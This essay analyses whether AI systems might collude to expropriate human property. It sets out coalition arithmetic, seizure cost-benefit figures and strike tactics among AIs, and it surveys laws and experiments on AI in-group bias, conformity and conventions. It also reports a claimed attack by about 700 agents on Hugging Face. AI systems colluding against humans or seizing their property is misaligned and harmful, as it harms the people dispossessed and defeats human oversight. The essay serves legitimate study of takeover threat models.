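On this step, Guive has the better argument if AIs keep becoming obsolete, humans own a modest share of the world's wealth, and nobody can be sure which rule the strongest AIs are following. His opponents have the better argument if humans own nearly everything, or if AIs can reliably tell that the expropriation will stop with humans.

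### Rival boundaries among AIs

Step two asks for a list of the other lines that people, or in this case AIs, could draw. Several are easy to foresee:

| Boundary | AIs on the wrong side | What the takers would gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human | None | Everything that humans own |
| Model generation | Older models | Computers that could run newer models |
| Developer | AIs from other companies or countries | The property of competitors |
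| Productivity | AIs without paid work | The savings of retired AIs |
| Mixed coalitions | AIs allied with the losing humans | The property of the other alliance |
| Nobody takes anything | None | Continued trust and trade |

The boundary between AIs and humans is the most conspicuous on the list today. Every AI could also agree to it, because no AI is on the wrong side of it. AIs from the same developer might find it easier to trust each other than to trust outsiders, but a coalition of only those AIs would need to be strong enough to defeat all the other AIs as well as the humans.

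Generation and productivity are more dangerous rivals to the boundary between AIs and humans, because an attack on humans would fit them too. An older model may share its designers, training and most of its values with the newest one, and still have reason to fear that the newest one wants its computers. Because the takers could run more copies of themselves on those computers, they might even gain more from attacking older AIs than from attacking humans.

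A commenter replied to Roko that copies of one model may share a goal so closely that they act as a single bloc. Roko suggested that everyone else could label such models and exclude them from the economy. That might work as a defence, but it would also teach AIs to sort one another by model. If owners and officials were already used to excluding certain models, it would be easier to use the same division to decide whose property to take.

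#### Coalitions of AIs and humans

Humans may be useful allies for an AI because they are weaker than other AIs. An AI that joins an all-AI coalition is left with partners who could be more dangerous than the humans were. This follows from the model of self-enforcing coalitions in step one, if we treat each group as a single player.

Suppose three groups of AIs have powers of 5, 4 and 3, and humans have 2. The two weaker groups and the humans have a combined power of 9, so they can defeat the strongest group. They are safe with each other afterwards, because none of them can beat the other two. The weaker AIs would rather join the humans than the strongest AIs, because they would hold a larger share of the winning coalition's power. The model therefore predicts that the weaker AIs and humans will ally against the strongest AIs.

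If humans have only 0.5, the prediction reverses. The group with 4 could overpower the humans and the group with 3 combined, so the mixed alliance is no longer safe for its weaker members. But the three groups of AIs can trust each other, and they have far more power than they need to take everything from the humans. A small amount of remaining human power can therefore determine whether the AIs divide or unite.

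Humans could also attract an AI by paying it to reveal what other AIs are planning. One defector might be enough to expose the whole coalition. But AIs that win together can share everything humans own, and humans are unlikely to credibly offer anything close to that. A human government might also be unable to promise that later governments would honour the deal.

#### What the law does to salience

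Posner's comparison of Malawi and Zambia in step two suggested that a difference becomes a political boundary when it is useful to someone. If the law treats every AI as property, every AI that wants anything for itself gains from overturning that rule. If some AIs own companies, others work for them, and both compete with human firms, the AIs' interests will often conflict.

Giving AIs only partial rights could preserve their common interest in taking from humans. Guive and Filan discussed letting a developer keep part of what its AI earns, because otherwise companies might have little reason to build AIs that can demand wages. If every AI had to pay its maker 10% of its earnings, each would gain from cancelling these claims, so all AIs would have a reason to unite against the humans who hold them. The arrangement would do less harm if AIs could pay off the claims or owned shares in them.

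The commenter who answered Roko has the better argument as long as the law treats AIs the same as each other but differently from humans, but Roko and Guive do if AIs differ in what they own, whom they work with and whose success they depend on.

### Sorting and crossing

It is easy to tell a living human from a computer in the same room. It is harder online, where an owner may be no more than a name and a password, but a coalition that controlled banks and land registers could demand proof of whether each owner was a human or an AI. Humans also cannot become AIs. By the tests in step three, the boundary looks harder to cross than almost any between human groups.

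Uploading could change this, because if a human mind could be copied onto a computer, AIs would have to decide whether the copy belonged with them. Filan would count it as human, while Guive pointed out that it should have many of the same abilities as an AI. The copy would be an insider under a rule based on what a mind runs on, but an outsider under one based on where it came from. As with the ancestry laws in step three, somebody would have to choose between these rules, and the choice would depend partly on who gained from it.

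The richest humans would probably be the first to cross the boundary. Suppose the richest tenth of people own 60% of all human property, and only they can afford to have their minds copied. If AIs accept the copies as members and let them keep what they own, most human property will be off limits before any expropriation begins. A coalition that wanted the property would therefore have good reason to define membership by origin. But this would require a record of where every mind came from, and some minds might combine copied human parts with artificial ones.

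Property is harder to sort than people. Many companies could have both AI and human shareholders. Taking only the human shares would leave the AI owners' shares formally untouched, but it could still ruin a company that depended on human customers or had borrowed against human land. Humans could also transfer property to an AI that managed it for their benefit. To find this property, the coalition would have to investigate what AIs owned, and an honest AI could lose property if the investigators made a mistake. The AIs who judged these cases would be tempted, like the officials in step three, to find more outsiders.

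A coalition of AIs also has to decide how to count its own members. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that it is unclear whether copies of a neural network are one AI or several. Suppose 100 AIs agree to share the proceeds equally, and one of them makes 100 copies of itself. It and its copies are now 101 of the 200 members and can claim just over half of the proceeds. The others would insist on a different rule, such as dividing the proceeds by existing wealth, but stronger and weaker AIs would disagree about which one. Caselli and Coleman's model in step three accounts for outsiders joining and diluting the shares, but not for members copying themselves.

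The boundary argument is stronger than the case against it on this step, as long as uploading stays rare and humans hold most of their property in their own names. Mixed ownership between humans and AIs weakens the argument more than individuals who are hard to classify as either, because it makes human losses hard to separate from AI losses.

### Gains and resistance

The older defence of human property is that AIs would lose valuable trade if they took it, which depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is strongest while AIs need people to build and repair things in the physical world. Once machines can do this work, AIs lose little by driving humans out of the economy, although any AI that sells or lends to humans would still lose its customers.

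Humans could also fight. Guive told Filan that weak groups have often inflicted heavy losses on stronger ones through insurgency and terrorism. Filan added that as AIs own more valuable things, humans have more to destroy, unless AIs also become much better at security. *If Anyone Builds It* expects humans to have too little leverage for this to protect them. It compares humans living among AIs to mice in a city whose laws give the mice most of the property and all the major decisions, and predicts that the city's human residents would soon hold the real power.

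The city of mice is a good argument against relying on legal title alone, but humans, unlike mice, can hire lawyers, sabotage a power station or offer one group of residents a deal against another, at least until AIs control the places where they might do so. The mice's city also starts with no residents who have built their careers and savings on the existing laws, whereas AIs that had entered the economy slowly might have done so.

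If trade and force offer humans little protection, most of the remaining cost of seizing their property comes from AIs' fear that they are next. Suppose humans own property worth 100. A quarter of it is lost in the seizure and the fighting costs 15, which leaves a gain of 60. AIs produce 100 a year among themselves, and the interest rate is 5%. A permanent 1% fall in their output would cost them 20 in present value, so a 3% fall would cancel the gain. If the AI economy were ten times as large and humans still owned only 100, a 0.3% fall would be enough.

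Guive's evidence that expropriation does far more damage than this comes from War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In his interview with Filan, he said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took from nearly everyone who owned a farm or a factory, including the people whose work the economy depended on. We can learn from these figures how much damage a general attack on property can do, but little about the effects of taking only from idle outsiders. The German share prices in step five are a closer comparison, and they showed little sign that other owners had become afraid.

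Weaker AIs could add to the cost by going on strike. In the example above, the gain of 60 is worth 3 a year. If the weaker AIs earn 40 a year in wages, they could cancel the gain for the strong AIs by holding out for a permanent rise of 7.5%. Like the merchants who boycotted Bruges, each striker would be tempted to go back to work while the others stayed out. Copies of a single model might resist this temptation better than the merchants did, because each would know that the others were likely to reason the same way.

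The strong AIs could respond by replacing the strikers. Whether they succeeded would depend on how easily the weaker AIs could destroy their computers and how much the economy needed small models, two questions that Guive and Filan left open. If the strikers were easy to replace, the weaker AIs would have good reason to be afraid but little power to act on that fear. They would help humans most if they organised before the strong AIs could do without them.

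Guive's opponents therefore have the better argument about whether AIs would gain from expropriating humans if machines can do all human work, AIs can protect their hardware, and most AIs believe that the expropriation will stop with humans. Guive's argument is stronger if the AI economy is large compared with what humans own, since even a slight loss of confidence would then cost AIs more than they could take. Humans who reinvest everything they earn could keep pace with that economy, but they would also remain worth expropriating.

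## What present laws and AI systems show about that boundary

Guive claims that denying AIs rights makes the division between AIs and humans more salient. If he is right, some American legislators have already begun to do this by ruling out legal personhood for AIs. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. People and companies both have it, and an AI without it cannot own anything.

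### State laws on AI personhood

Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status*, in force since July 2022, "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Companies, towns and other organisations that were already legal persons keep that status. This was the first such law in the country, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article published by the California Law Review. The law was still in the state's code in 2026.

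The Idaho bill was aimed mainly at animals and natural resources, not AIs. East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, an Associated Press story, says its sponsor wanted to stop people from giving them a person's legal rights in order to protect them.

Utah's list is longer. Under Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), in force since May 2024, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" an AI or anything in ten other categories, including land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood to include the rights of legal persons other than individuals, so Utah has also ruled out Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts as corporations do.

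The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, has challenged the Utah law in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional on its face. The ban's wording in the 2026 Utah Code is the same as in 2024.

An Ohio bill that concerns only AIs would declare them nonsentient and deny them legal personhood, as Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. They could not own property, marry, bear liability or hold a leadership position in a business. The ban on leadership matters because an AI that ran a company could control property without owning it. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions such as learning or problem solving, so the most capable AI would have the same status as a simple chatbot.

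Representative Thad Claggett introduced the bill in September 2025, and a House committee held hearings that October and November, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page listed it as still in committee in April 2026. It will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends.

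No jurisdiction seems to have given an AI personhood or the right to own property. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused, but the Commission never proposed such a law.

The American bans have changed little in practice, because AIs already could not own property. But they make it harder to grant AIs rights later, because courts can no longer recognise those rights case by case and legislators would have to vote for them openly.

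The Idaho and Utah laws group AIs with rivers and animals, separating humans and their organisations from everything else. Ohio's bill would single out AIs. None of the three distinguishes between AIs by developer, model generation or productivity, so all AIs would share the grievance that Guive warns about.

### A taste for AI-written text

A legal boundary need not influence how AIs behave. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested in *AI–AI bias* whether language models already treat humans and AIs differently. They had five models choose between two texts about the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. They used 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films, and showed each pair of texts in both orders. They did not tell the models who had written each text.

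Human research assistants made the same choices for texts by two of the models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each side chose the item with the AI-written description:

| Item | GPT-4's text, models choosing | GPT-4's text, humans choosing | GPT-3.5's text, models choosing | GPT-3.5's text, humans choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
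| Film | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Both models and humans usually preferred GPT-4's abstracts, which may have been better written. That explanation fits the product descriptions less well, because people mostly preferred the human-written ones while the models strongly preferred GPT-4's. But there were only 13 human judges, six for each kind of item, so the gap between models and people in general could be larger or smaller. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

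The percentages may also understate the models' preference. Some models often chose whichever text came first, or second, regardless of content. Suppose a model chooses by position in 40% of pairs and picks the AI's text in 80% of the rest. Because each pair appears in both orders, the choices made by position split evenly, and the model picks the AI's text only 68% of the time overall.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that without labels the models may have favored a certain style rather than AI authorship itself. In that case a human can get the same treatment by paying for an AI to write the advertisement, an expense that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". By the standards of step three, this boundary is very cheap to cross, so a coalition could not rely on it to exclude humans.

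The same data can show whether models favour their own writing over that of other models. Such a preference would suggest a boundary between individual AIs rather than one around AIs as a group. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) compared how often each model chose its own text with the rate expected from how much all the models liked that text and how much that model liked AI text in general. The models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference small enough to be chance. The method had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.4 points, so it could have missed a smaller preference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from the same developer, did not favour each other's text either.

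Żatuchin, who also works for Rankfor.AI, concludes that the models share a preference for AI-written text. This fits a boundary between AIs and humans better than one between developers, but preferring the same kind of advertisements is very different from being willing to act together.

### Dividing agents into groups

Later experiments tell the models who belongs to which group. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) had already given reason to expect favouritism. It examined how 77 models complete sentences beginning with words such as "We are". Nearly all the models without further training to follow instructions or suit users' preferences favoured their own group and disparaged others, as did some models with such training.

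Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether this favouritism extends to dividing resources. They ran 64 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and had them all play pupils at the same school. In one setting, they split the agents at random into two groups. In the second, they put all 64 in one group and told them the other group was entirely human.

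An agent then chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two other pupils. When the two came from different groups, the first pupil was always from the agent's own group. In one version, the middle option, the seventh, gave both pupils 12 points, while the fourth gave 15 to the first pupil and 9 to the second. The average choice in this version was 4.17 when both groups consisted of agents and 6.72 when the other group was human. Two other versions, with different exchange rates between the pupils' points, gave the same pattern. The small differences in the human setting could all have been due to chance.

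The agents therefore favoured their own group over other AIs but not over humans, the reverse of what a coalition of AIs against humans would need. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which held only while the agents believed the others were human. When the researchers undermined that belief, the favouritism returned. The agents then treated people roughly as they treated AIs from another group, so the result shows a weakness in the norm rather than hostility to humans as such.

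The results are harder to apply to the boundary between AIs and humans because an agent playing a middle-school pupil may not think of itself as an AI. The agents also knew that their own outcomes depended on what others gave them, so some may have favoured their own group expecting the same in return. This expectation is close to the one that holds a coalition together, but the experiment did not measure it separately.

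#### Whose wrong answers models follow

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told models explicitly that they were AIs. They gave 12 models questions with a single correct answer, after showing them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong one. The researchers then measured how often a model gave up its own answer for the group's. With no group labels, this happened 13.3% of the time. The labels changed the rate as follows:

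| Division | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue group or green group | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models followed other AIs more often than they followed unlabelled participants. They followed humans slightly less often than unlabelled participants, but that difference could have been chance. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to defer to people, or that models treat unlabelled participants as human by default.

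The division between AIs and humans made the least difference of the three. The gap between the two majorities was 5.6 percentage points for that division, 9.5 for model families and 12.2 for arbitrary colour labels. So these models were readier to discount a rival family of AIs than to discount humans, and the colour labels had more than twice the effect of the AI-human boundary that the argument relies on. However, the experiment measured only whose answers the models trusted, which doesn't show whether an AI would want to take property from a group whose answers it trusts.

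In some trials, one participant gave the correct answer. The model followed its own group's wrong majority about as often as before when this dissenter belonged to its group, but more often when the dissenter belonged to the other group, 21.4% of the time on average across the three divisions. Dissent from an outsider can thus strengthen a group's agreement, though this effect was smallest when the outsider was human.

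Most of the group effects disappeared when Soffer and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering. With reasoning, the models followed an unlabelled wrong majority only 6.7% of the time, and whether its members were AIs or humans no longer made a clear difference. The colours still had a small effect. An AI with time to plan an expropriation would presumably reason about it, so the results with reasoning are probably more relevant.

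Outside such experiments, the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that July. This shows that many agents acted together against an outside owner, but not that they drew a boundary against humans.

### Conventions and focal points among models

A coalition of AIs would also need a shared expectation about where expropriation would stop. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how such expectations arise among copies of one model. In most of their runs, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered only its last five meetings and did not know it was part of a larger population.

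With three of the four models, nearly every agent used the same letter after about 15 rounds. The oldest model took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. No agent had aimed at a convention for the whole group, so such a convention can evidently form from the efforts of separate pairs.

Testing agents one at a time did not reveal which convention a population would adopt. In trials with two letters, agents without memory chose each about equally often, but populations settled on one much more often than the other. If property conventions form the same way, a developer could find that each AI has no initial preference between respecting everyone's property and respecting only that of AIs, and still fail to predict which rule a population of them would adopt.

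The researchers then added agents who always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. In a population of 48, 2% is a single agent. One model abandoned the less favoured letter without any of these added agents. An insider therefore cannot use the number of AIs that follow a convention today to judge how safe it is.

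No member of these populations gained more from one letter than from the other. A group of AIs trying to change a property rule would usually have something to gain, and those who lost by the change would have a reason to resist. All four models date from 2023 or 2024. Each population contained copies of only one model, so the experiment also doesn't show how a convention would spread between models from different developers.

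*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different models recognise the same focal points. More than 20 models answered the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In these questions, each player tries to choose the same answer as a stranger. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options. On a question with five options, players who choose at random score about 1, and players who all agree score 5.

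When explicitly asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often matched one another by choosing something with a cultural meaning, while the models relied more on cues such as an option's place in the middle of a set. More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes led models to choose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. But the models did as well as people or better when asked to choose the answer most culturally relevant to humans.

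Models from the same family matched each other more often than mixed groups did. If this carries over to harder problems, a coalition of one developer's models would agree on an unspoken rule more easily than a coalition of all AIs, even though the boundary around all AIs is more conspicuous. The experiment did not include a choice between those two boundaries, so it cannot show which one the models would pick.

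Aharon and colleagues also tested how a model and a human divide property. Two players each decided who should get each disc on a board. If they agreed, the chosen player received the disc's value, and if they disagreed, both lost 20% of that value. The researchers paired choices by GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, with those students had made in an earlier study. The model left few discs in dispute and behaved much like a strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player. Without special instructions, it earned about 28.5 points on average and the students earned 32. An AI and a human can therefore recognise the same boundary between their property, at least when disagreement penalises both.

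### Agents with nothing to lose

None of the agents in these experiments had property that it could lose after the humans had lost theirs, and today's AI systems own nothing outside the laboratory. So the results cannot show whether AIs would fear that their own property would be taken next.

An insider who owns nothing should accept risks that an insider with property should refuse. In one example in step one, an insider who owned 8 and could gain 2 from the outsiders should refuse if his risk of being next was above 20%. If he started with nothing and could gain the same 2, he should accept even a 90% risk, because a one-in-ten chance of keeping 2 is better than having nothing. Only some other possible loss, such as being shut down, could make him hesitate.

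If a present-day model joined every coalition against humans in a simulated economy, that would be alarming for other reasons, but it would not refute Guive's argument, which is about AIs with savings to protect. Consistent refusal would not support the argument either, because the model's training alone might explain it.
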